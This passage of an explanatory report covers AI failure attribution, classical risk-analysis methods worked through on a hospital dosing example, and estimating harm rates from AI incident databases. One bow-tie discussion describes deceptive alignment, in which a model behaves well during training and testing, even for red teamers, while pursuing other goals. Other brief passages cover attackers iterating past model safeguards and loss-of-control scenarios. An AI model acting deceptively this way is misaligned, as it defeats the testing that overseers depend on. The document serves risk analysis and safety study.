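| Invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

One of the 45 runs in the last column seems to be missing from the published shares.

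These are shares of failures, so they must be multiplied by a failure rate to give frequencies. GPT-4o, an older model, attempted 115 retail tasks once each and failed 39 of them (34%). It failed about 11% of all the tasks because it lacked information. The categories also mix root causes, such as a missing tool, with failure modes, such as misreading a tool's output.

#### How far people agree

The accuracy figures are valid only if the human labels are right. Zhang and colleagues' three experts marked 15–30% of their labels as uncertain before discussing them. Barke and colleagues' annotators agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.89 on a sample of 30 runs, but they shared detailed written categories.

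*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave three experts much less guidance. In each of 289 logs, the experts marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it could reasonably start by writing code. The paper concludes that a failure often has several plausible causes and that scoring against a single label underrates models. Language models also disagree with each other. In *ReCast* (2026), three of them judged 1,496 failed runs and all chose the same root-cause step in 766.

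#### Testing a cause by changing it

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log cannot settle such disagreements, because a reader can't distinguish an event that caused the failure from one that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the agent to an intermediate state, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue.

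Restoring the state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system in which tools failed at random. With a 20% failure rate, 20 of the 24 restored copies behaved differently from the original run, although the saved files were identical. The files did not record the random-number generator's position. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 copies matched the original run.

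Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this kind of test to score diagnoses. A model reads a failed run and replaces one action, and the original agent then continues from that point five times. As a control, the agent also continues five times from its own original action, because it sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway:

Causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

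The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on 62 failures that recurred when the agent tried again. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any of the models. According to the paper, an effective repair need not target the earliest cause, since a later action can still save a run that went wrong early. *DoVer* (2025), which tests suspected causes in a similar way, rescued 18–28% of failed runs on web-based tasks.

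These experiments are much stronger evidence of cause than labels are, but they usually identify something closer to a trigger than to a root cause. Correcting one misread search result fixes one run, but the agent may misread the next result in the same way. To find the root cause, researchers would have to change something that persists, such as the agent's instructions or the format of the search results, and compare failure rates over many runs.

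### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a system-safety engineer at MIT, objects to searching for a root cause at all. She argues that accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that its legs produced brief signals as they unfolded, which was normal, and the software registered these as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Investigators who look only for a broken part will miss accidents like this, and if they insist on a single cause, they may fix it and leave the rest of the problem in place.

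A root cause doesn't have to be a broken part. Nobody had required the software to ignore signals from the unfolding legs, and adding that requirement would probably have saved the lander, so the missing requirement passes the counterfactual test. The test also allows an accident to have more than one root cause.

One example is pedestrian detection in self-driving cars. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard detectors recognise lighter-skinned pedestrians better than darker-skinned ones. They suggest several possible causes, including biased training data and a poor choice of loss function, the formula that determines how heavily each mistake counts during training.

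Suppose a detector misses 20 in 1,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians and 50 in 1,000 darker-skinned ones, a gap of 30 per 1,000. The cameras meet their specification, the detector passes its target for average accuracy, and the brakes work. A search for a broken part would find nothing, as Leveson would predict. But nobody set a limit on the gap, and a limit of 10 per 1,000 would have stopped the release. This would fall under inadequate planning of performance requirements in the 2023 framework.

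Now suppose the engineers retrain the detector in three ways:

| Change | Remaining gap per 1,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| More balanced training data | 20 | 10 |
| New loss function | 25 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 25 |

The combined effect of the two changes is larger than the sum of their separate effects. This could happen if the old loss function gave the model little reason to learn from the added examples. Both conditions are root causes, but there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

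One convention is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the engineers could make the changes. Balancing the data reduces the gap by 10 if it comes first and by 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15. The loss function's share is 10. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the same method to divide responsibility among the steps of an agent's run, but has so far been validated only on synthetic cases. These shares are misleading as forecasts, because an engineer who only balances the data will reduce the gap by 10, not 15.

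Leveson's objection is stronger when we consider the whole car. A pedestrian the detector misses gets hurt only if the car is also going too fast to stop. Driving more slowly at night might prevent more injuries than retraining the detector, but a developer checking a list of flaws in data and models could easily overlook that option. Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts from interactions like this one between detection and speed. However, slower driving would not change the unequal miss rates, so it would remove a root cause of the injuries but not of the discrimination.

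## Connecting causes to outcomes

In the self-driving car example, the car hits a pedestrian only if the detector misses them and the car is also going too fast to stop. To estimate how often this happens, an analyst has to work out how the two conditions combine. Engineers have several standard methods for this, each built around a different question:

| Method | Question for the analyst | Main assumption |
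|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Which combinations of events could cause this failure? | Each event either happens or doesn't |
| Event tree | Once this event has happened, how could things end? | The analyst knows which later events matter, and in what order |
| Bow-tie | What could lead to this event, what could follow, and which safeguards act on each side? | Causes run in one direction through one central event |
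| Failure mode and effects analysis | If this part fails in this way, what happens? | The system has separate parts, which fail one at a time |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Which control actions would be unsafe, and why might somebody take them? | The system consists of controllers, actions and feedback |
| Bayesian network | How does the probability of one event change once we know about others? | No event can influence itself through a loop |

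### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) divides the work into eight steps. The analyst first states the objective, defines the top event, sets the scope, chooses a level of detail and agrees on rules for naming and modelling events. The analyst then draws the tree, evaluates it and interprets the results.

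To draw the tree, the analyst writes down the immediate causes of the top event, then the immediate causes of each of those, and so on. An analyst who jumps straight to the basic causes can miss how they combine. The tree ends in basic events, ideally at the level where failure data exist. For example, a valve has over a hundred parts, but there is little or no data on how often each part fails, so NASA advises treating the valve as one component.

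Gates connect the events. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(B | A) is the conditional probability of B given that A has occurred. If A and B are independent, it equals P(B), and the analyst can multiply the two events' probabilities to get the probability that both occur. For rare events, the last term of the OR formula is so small that analysts usually leave it out. For example, if two independent events each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1.99%, and leaving out the last term gives 2%.

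A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller set within it would be enough. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give the example of a computer with one power supply, one bus (the connection between its parts), two processors and three memory units. It can keep running after losing one processor and one memory unit. The minimal cut sets while the computer is in use are:

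- the power supply
- the bus
- both processors
- any two of the three memory units, which makes three sets

The list shows that the second processor does not protect against a power failure, because both processors use the same supply. The analyst can also use the list to quickly estimate the probability of the top event, by multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding up the results. According to NASA, the answer is accurate to within about 10% if every basic event has a probability below 0.1. The multiplication assumes that the basic events are independent.

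The same events can give very different probabilities depending on which gates connect them in a fault tree. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight, OR precise targeting of voters, OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. AND usually binds more tightly than OR, so amplification alone would destabilise the election, even if there were no fakes to amplify. A more sensible tree would connect the same four events differently, requiring the fakes, the oversight failure and either targeting or amplification.

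### The hospital group's tree

For the hospital group, the top event is that a wrong dose reaches a patient:

- **A wrong dose reaches a patient** (OR)
  - **An error from outdated data gets through** (AND)
    - Outdated data lead to a wrong draft: 200 in a million
    - The pharmacist misses this error: 5%
  - **A unit error gets through** (AND)
    - A misread unit leads to a wrong draft: 100 in a million
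    - The pharmacist misses this error: 5%

The AND gates give 10 and 5 in a million, and the OR gate adds them to get 15 in a million. At a million instructions a year, that is 15 cases, of which 10% cause serious harm. The result is 1.5 serious harms a year, the same as in the original risk table.

Now suppose the pharmacists check doses against the same outdated data. They catch only 50% of the errors that the data cause, though they still catch 95% of unit errors:

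| Pathway | Errors per year | Reach patients, separate data | Reach patients, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | 200 | 10 (5%) | 100 (50%) |
| Misread units | 100 | 5 (5%) | 5 (5%) |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 105 |
| Serious harms | | 1.5 | 10.5 |

Serious harms rise sevenfold although the AI system makes as many errors as before. An audit that planted unit errors in the drafts and counted how many the pharmacists caught would still find 95%, so it would not detect the change. Such an audit measures P(miss | unit error), but the tree has to be calculated with P(miss | error from outdated data).

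The outdated data are a common cause, a single condition that makes several failures likely at once. Here they both produce the error and weaken the check. One way to model this is to add the common cause to the tree. For example, the pharmacists might look up the dose in the same outdated data for about 47% of these drafts and approve the error each time. If they catch 95% of the errors in the other drafts, they miss about 50% overall.

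In this version of the tree, adding another check would help little. Suppose a second pharmacist reviews every draft and looks up the same drugs in the same data. Serious harms would fall only from 10.5 to about 9.5 a year, because both pharmacists would approve the same 47%. An analyst who assumed that every check was independent and missed 5% of errors would expect a fall from 1.5 to 0.075. Giving the pharmacists a separate, current reference would reduce serious harms to 1.5 a year. Correcting the shared data would reduce them to 0.5, since only the unit errors would remain.

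Engineers often know that common causes exist without being able to list them. In an example from NASA, a system fails only if all three of its identical components fail, and each component fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of 1 in a billion. If 1% of component failures have a cause that makes all three fail, the probability is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high.

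That 1% is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The beta-factor model adds only this one parameter, but it assumes that a shared cause disables every component. More complex models also allow a cause to disable two components out of three, which takes a second parameter. Both approaches are much better than assuming independence. NASA calls calculated probabilities of one in a billion or less "fictitious", because they usually mean that the analyst has missed a more likely route to failure.

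### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree traces what can follow from an initiating event. Course material from the University of Idaho describes seven steps for building one. The analyst defines the system, identifies possible accidents, picks the initiating events, lists the safeguards that should respond, draws the tree, finds the probability that each safeguard fails, and calculates the probability of each outcome. If nobody has measured how often a safeguard fails, the analyst can estimate it with a fault tree.

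The tree splits at each safeguard, usually into success and failure. With the shared data, the event tree for the 200 errors from outdated data has three outcomes:

| Pharmacist's check | Effect on the patient | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the error | None | 100 |
| Misses the error | No serious harm | 90 |
| Misses the error | Serious harm | 10 |

The 50% at the first split applies only to this initiating event. Unit errors need their own tree, with a 5% miss rate. A tree with ten yes-or-no events could have up to 1,024 outcomes, so analysts end a branch once later events no longer matter.

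A bow-tie diagram puts the causes of a central event on the left and its consequences on the right. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM) Bowtie* (2022), guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, describes the diagram's parts. The analyst names a hazard and the top event, which is the point where people lose control of the hazard, then adds the threats that could cause the event and the consequences that could follow. Barriers on the left prevent the event, and barriers on the right limit the damage. An escalation factor is a condition that weakens a barrier.

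De Ruijter and Guldenmund's *The bowtie method* distinguishes two main types of bow-tie. Most quantitative bow-ties join a fault tree to an event tree and calculate a risk. Qualitative bow-ties use simpler chains of cause and effect to explain a risk to an audience.

In a bow-tie for the hospital group, the top event could be a wrong draft. The outdated data would appear twice, on the left as a threat and on the right as an escalation factor that weakens the pharmacists' check. A reader could easily miss that both entries refer to the same data. Touzet and colleagues' bow-tie for loss of control over a powerful AI agent has a similar problem. One of its threats is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals. One of its barriers is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A deceptive model might behave well for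 the testers too, so the threat could also disable the barrier.

ICAO considers bow-ties most useful for hardware and simple systems. Its guidance warns of a significant risk of oversimplification, particularly for highly automated systems.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system. The analyst lists every way each part could fail, then records the effect on its surroundings and on the whole system, how people would notice the failure, and what would limit the damage. A risk assessment guide from the US offshore energy regulator, BSEE (2017), gives the example of a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency. If its cutting blades fail to close during a pressure surge, fluid from the well could reach the drill floor. The crew would notice an unusually high flow of drilling mud and could send a remotely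 operated vehicle to intervene.

For the hospital group, one row would be "dosing table: out of date", with wrong drafts as the effect. Another would be "pharmacist: misses an error". An extended version of the method also ranks the rows, sometimes by a risk priority number. The harm requires both failures, but the method treats each one separately. BSEE considers it impractical to work through combinations by hand in even a moderately complex system. Analysts can't solve this by joining the rows into a fault tree, because the table may not list every cause and doesn't show how causes combine. But they can use the table to check a finished fault tree for missing events.

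### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is Nancy Leveson's method for finding accidents that can happen without a broken part. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers act on a process and receive feedback about it. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

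The analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe: the controller might fail to take it, take it when it causes a hazard, take it at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. The last step is to explain how these unsafe actions could happen. In the hospital, for example, a pharmacist might approve a wrong dose. The pharmacist may have followed the procedure but relied on outdated data. In STPA, this counts as a flaw in the controller's information, so the analyst has a reason to ask where that information comes from.

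In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published argument that an AI company's safeguards would stop its own AI agent from leaking sensitive information. The analysis produced a list of unsafe control actions and found causes that an unstructured search might miss, though a careful fault tree might also have found them. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations and to check what they cover.

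*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the steps of STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE, which covers both the development and operation of AI systems. Covering development matters in the hospital group's case because the decision not to assign anyone to update the data came long before the first wrong draft. STPA can reveal such a decision, but it doesn't give the probability that it will cause harm.

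### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. An arrow from A to B means that the probability of B depends directly on A. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of the entries in these tables:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. In the hospital network, arrows run from the outdated data to both the wrong draft and the missed check, so the common cause is easy to see. The network can also directly represent a check that misses 50% of errors, whereas a standard fault tree needs an extra event for this.

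An analyst can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its cause. If a wrong dose has reached a patient, the probability that outdated data caused it is 100/105, or 95%. With separate data, it would be 10/15, or 67%. After finding a few such cases, the hospital group can update its estimates and decide what to inspect first.

The drawback of this flexibility is that it can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ of them. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that connects misaligned AI, insufficient testing and adversarial attacks to harmful outcomes. If an outcome depends directly on all three causes, experts have to estimate 8 probabilities for it. With ten causes, they would need to estimate 1,024.

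A common shortcut, the noisy-OR model, needs only one probability for each cause and one for all other causes combined, so ten causes require 11 probabilities. But it assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the outcome. It would therefore be a poor way to model misaligned AI and insufficient testing together, because insufficient testing matters mainly when something is wrong with the model.

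### Published pathways for advanced AI

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps one example scenario for each of six risks:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | A cyberattack | Damage to critical infrastructure, for example |
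| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | A destabilised geopolitical environment | Almost any trigger | International conflict and war |

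In the biological scenario, a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. Safeguards can act early, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions. Three of them, intent, entity and competency, closely match dimensions that Gipiškis and colleagues use for risk sources, with competency as the split between capabilities and inadequacies. The other four are:

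- **Polarity:** whether one agent or several are involved
- **Linearity:** whether causes follow a simple chain or interact, for example through feedback
- **Reach:** whether the harm spreads beyond those involved in the activity
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect

The dimensions help in choosing safeguards and methods of analysis. For example, checking customers' identities makes sense for intentional misuse, and Chin suggests STPA for non-linear risks. But some of the classifications are doubtful. Chin classes the reach of biological weapons as internal, which means the harm mostly stays with those involved, but an epidemic would mainly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack.

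The pathways for weapons and cyberattacks could be turned into event trees fairly easily, since each starts from a definite event. The geopolitical pathway could not, because it starts from "any event", and an analyst can't estimate how often that occurs. Chin acknowledges that environmental harm builds up continuously without a single triggering event, and that the pathways have no probabilities and cover only one scenario per risk. The pathways are best read as first drafts of the qualitative half of a risk model.

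Touzet and colleagues describe two other attempts. Barrett and Baum drew fault trees in 2017 for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, also without numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a formula in 2025:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The formula correctly uses conditional probabilities. But Wisakanto and colleagues also describe ways a risk can grow along its pathway, such as accumulation, correlated failures and exploitation by adversaries. The formula has no separate terms for these, so anyone estimating the risk has to account for their effects in the three probabilities.

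### A model without separate parts

A fault tree for an aircraft can use measured failure rates for its pumps and valves. A neural network has no such parts. Its developers can list its billions of parameters, but they can't say how often each one "fails" or which ones produce a given error.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects more generally to using fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis for AI. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, which fails randomly at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic because they come from the design, and they recur until someone changes it. Machine-learning models are harder still to assess, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

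The objection is right about the inside of the model, but an analyst can treat the whole model as one component. The hospital group does this when it counts 200 errors per million instructions. However, this rate depends on how people use the system. If the system gets every order for certain drugs wrong, and those orders make up 200 of every million instructions, the error rate is 200 per million. If doctors start ordering these drugs twice as often, the rate doubles even though the model has not changed.

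Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which a system should work, and assessing the whole system within it. Developers of self-driving cars already do this, because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For the hospital group, the domain might specify the wards, the drugs and the people who check the drafts.

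The remedy works well for a narrow product but takes a lot of work for a general-purpose model, because each intended use needs its own assessment. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 fields of application, from law to human health. Even if the analyst estimated only one failure rate per field for each of four kinds of user, that would be 68 rates, and a new version of the model could change all of them.

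### Attackers who adapt

Unlike failing components, attackers can learn from earlier attempts. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker who has failed 100 times can apply what they learned to the 101st attempt. Treating the attempts as independent therefore underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 10%. If each failure instead raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points, the hundredth attempt has a 10% chance, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99%. The second calculation adds only one parameter, the rate of learning, but the result depends heavily on it.

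Attackers also try another route when one is blocked, whereas replacing a weak valve doesn't make the other valves more likely to fail. Removing a minimal cut set that accounts for half of the estimated risk might therefore reduce the risk by much less than half. NASA's handbook advises against modelling unforeseen human actions, because there is almost no limit to what people might do. That may be reasonable for mistakes by a trained crew, but a model of misuse has to account for the attacker's ingenuity.

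Touzet and colleagues suggest two tools for modeling dependence between events, both of which Perrier proposed for AI in 2025. One is the Markov chain, which represents an attack as a series of states, with a probability of moving from each state to another. The states can include what the attacker has learned. An attack with five stages and four levels of knowledge has 20 states and up to 380 possible moves between them, although an analyst can rule out many. Combining models multiplies their numbers of states. In NASA's example, three separate models with 1,000 states each are easy to solve, but a single model of all their combinations would have a billion states.

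A copula is a function that describes how several uncertain quantities vary together, separately from how each one varies alone. It is useful when two safeguards tend to fail together for unknown reasons. The common Gaussian copula needs one correlation for each pair of quantities, so ten quantities require 45 correlations. It also tends to underestimate how often extreme values occur together, which is a serious flaw in a model of catastrophes. Other copulas avoid this, but choosing between them requires data on joint extremes, which are rare. A copula also doesn't predict how an attacker will respond when a defence changes, which requires a model of the attacker's choices.

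### Feedback loops

Suppose the hospital group lets its AI system use previously approved drafts as reference data. A wrong draft that gets past the pharmacists can then cause errors in later drafts, which can also become reference data. A Bayesian network can't represent this loop directly, because its arrows can't lead back to where they started. Standard fault trees have the same restriction. NASA's solution is to cut the loop. When two systems depend on each other, the first system's tree includes failures that begin inside the second, but not failures in the second that the first caused.

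Cutting the loop makes the calculation possible but can give the wrong answer. If 105 wrong doses reach patients in the first year, and each leads to an average of 0.5 more the following year, the yearly totals are:

| Year | From the original causes | From last year's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| 2 | 105 | 52.5 | 157.5 |
| 3 | 105 | 78.75 | 183.75 |
| Long run | 105 | 105 | 210 |

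Without the loop, the estimate would stay at 105, half the long-run figure. If each error led to one or more new errors the following year, the total would keep growing until someone intervened.

A dynamic Bayesian network can represent feedback loops by giving each variable a separate copy for each period. This year's errors can then influence next year's reference data without any arrow pointing back in time. Three variables followed monthly for a year become 36. If the process stays the same, the analyst can reuse the same probabilities every month and mainly needs to add the starting conditions and the strength of the feedback. But if the developer replaces the model every three months, the analyst may need four sets of probabilities for the year, each based on little data.

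STPA includes feedback from the start, though without numbers, so it can help an analyst find the loops before deciding which to quantify. In the hospital, the loop from approved drafts back to the reference data would be worth the extra parameters because it eventually doubles the harm.

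## Estimating frequency from recorded incidents

The hospital group's trees and tables all started from known numbers, such as 200 errors a year from outdated data. In practice, somebody has to estimate these numbers from incident records, which are usually incomplete.

### Frequency, probability and belief

A frequency is the number of events per unit of exposure, such as serious harms per year or per million instructions, and it can be larger than 1. A probability per use is the chance that a single use leads to the event, so it lies between 0 and 1. A degree of belief is how confident someone is, given what they know, in a statement such as "at least one patient will come to serious harm next year".

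An analyst can convert between them if events occur independently and at a steady rate:

Frequency per year = probability per use × uses per year

P(at least one event) = 1 − e^(−frequency × time)

Frequency = −ln(1 − P) ÷ time

The second formula gave the hospital group's 78% chance of at least one serious harm in a year. The third formula converts a probability like this back into a frequency. An expert's estimate of a 10% chance of at least one event in a year implies a frequency of 0.105 events a year, which is almost the same number, but an estimate of 95% implies 3 events a year, which is much higher than 0.95.

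The 78% figure is right only for someone who is sure of the frequency. Suppose a manager thinks that 0.5 and 2.5 harms a year are equally likely. The average is still 1.5, but the chance of at least one harm is 39% at the lower frequency and 92% at the higher, so the manager should be only 66% confident that at least one will occur.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose the hospital group receives six reports of serious harm from wrong doses in one year. The best estimate of the rate is the count divided by the exposure, or six reports a year. But a count this small could easily have been four or nine by chance. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count *k* when the expected number is μ:

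P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ ÷ k!

The usual 95% confidence interval comes from asking which rates would make six a surprising result. At 2.2 reports a year, six or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time. At 13.1 a year, six or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from 2.2 to 13.1 reports a year. For any count *k* over an exposure *T*, a spreadsheet can find the limits from the chi-squared distribution:

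Lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2k) ÷ 2T

Upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2k + 2) ÷ 2T

The 95% means that, over many uses, at least 95% of the intervals this method produces will contain the true rate. It is not a degree of belief about this particular hospital. With 60 reports over ten years, the interval would narrow to between 4.6 and 7.7 a year, provided the system stayed the same throughout.

One year's count is enough to cast doubt on the original risk table. If the true rate were 1.5 serious harms a year, fewer than one year in 200 would have six or more. The version of the table in which the pharmacists check doses against the same outdated data predicted 10.5 a year, which is inside the interval.

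The calculation assumes that the harms are independent, which is false if they share a cause. If one bad update to the dosing table caused four of the six harms, the hospital group has seen only three separate events, with an interval of 0.6 to 8.8 a year. Treating the six as independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

### The public records

The hospital group has its own reports, but anyone who wants to estimate how often AI causes harm more widely has to rely mainly on public records, which draw mostly on the news. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports that people send in. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the same reports into categories, as its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a third record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and sets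 out its definitions and methods in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

| | AI Incident Database | MIT AI Incident Tracker | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | The same incidents | Incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have |
| Collection | Volunteers submit reports and human editors review them | Language models classify the database's reports | Language models filter the world's news every day |
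| Latest totals | 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 | About 1,600 incidents in all | About 19,660 incidents and hazards in all by early December 2026 |
| Causes | One of its taxonomies covers technical failures | Who or what caused the harm, whether on purpose, and when | No field for causes among those the OECD names |

The yearly totals for the AI Incident Database come from Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI. They will change because editors keep adding old events, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years are never final. New entries are arriving faster. The database added 108 between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July, and by mid-November it had reached entry number 1828.

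A fairly small group of people decides what gets into the database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors just read about an incident and submit the article.

The OECD monitor starts from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models screen about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep those that look like incidents or hazards. The OECD's description gives the number kept each day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

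Neither of the two incident records that code causes can supply the root-cause frequencies that a risk model needs. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes Goals, Methods, and Failures, which has a field for known technical failures. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), coders also record likely causes, because news reports often leave the cause uncertain. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses the MIT causal taxonomy, whose categories are much broader. It classes about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as arising before deployment. The hospital group's outdated data and misread units would probably both be classed as unintentional harm by an AI after deployment.

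### How far coders agree on causes

The clearest test of agreement between coders comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of incidents involving children, most of which came from the OECD monitor. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. By convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80, so the researchers treat all their findings about failures as provisional. The coders had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use.

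That study assigns each incident one primary failure, the one closest to the harm. In one case, an AI system at a US school mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The study codes this as a failure of reliability. It mentions that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded, but doesn't count the missing check as a failure. An analyst who used the data to estimate how often a missing human check leads to harm would get too low a number.

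The engineers in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* agreed with each other much more closely (kappa 0.89) than the coders of news stories did. But the engineers were sorting a narrow range of technical failures, while the coders had to judge anything from a chatbot's design to a school's procedures.

The tracker's team ran a smaller test in which two experts and eight language models classified ten incidents. The models were scored against the answers the experts settled on after discussion, while the human baseline was how often the two experts had agreed with each other beforehand. Every model beat this baseline on causes, but that doesn't show that the models were more accurate than the experts. If two experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree in about two thirds of cases, so a model that is right 70% of the time would beat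 the baseline and still be worse than either expert. The experts also disagreed a good deal about how severe the harms were, with a weighted kappa of 0.31.

### From events to reports

The number of reports depends on three things that a raw count cannot separate:

Reports = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through to appear in an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of harms got through each stage, only 12% would reach the database. Dramatic harms to English-speaking users of well-known chatbots are the most likely to get through. Harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes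 in a non-English-speaking country may never appear.

If staff at the hospital group report between 10% and 50% of serious harms, six reports imply between 12 and 60 harms. This range ignores chance variation in the number of reports. Dividing the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.2, by 50% and the upper end, 13.1, by 10% widens the range to about 4 to 131 harms a year. More years of reports would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about what share of harms staff report.

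The hospital group can estimate that share by looking for harms in a second way. Suppose a team reviews patients' charts and finds ten serious harms, three of which are among the six reports. Staff reported 30% of the harms the team found, so if they reported the same share of all harms, there were 20 in total. Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but the worst injuries are probably the easiest for both to find, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate of 20 too low. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor in the same way would be much less reliable, because both depend on the press and will miss the same harms.

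Journalists and editors decide which harms become visible, and their interests change. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes noticing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election while editing the AI Incident Database, then searching the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

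The OECD tries to correct for press attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. OECD (2026) reported in January that incidents were rising but that this share was stable, and the OECD monitor's website now says the share has fallen. The share is useful for studying the news, but it isn't a rate of harm. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, the share would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

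Incident counts depend heavily on whether they include near misses. In spring 2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so including hazards raised the total by 58%. The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling earlier events. Until it finishes, a jump between 2024 and 2025 could come from the new method. People also apply the same definition differently, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points to three recorded incidents that would not qualify under some definitions.

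The OECD monitor can count the same event more than once. It adds new articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events, so a lawsuit over a death can create a new incident months afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained.

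A single database entry often covers many cases of harm. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers a romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims. TIME cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. An analyst could record those images as one incident or as thousands.

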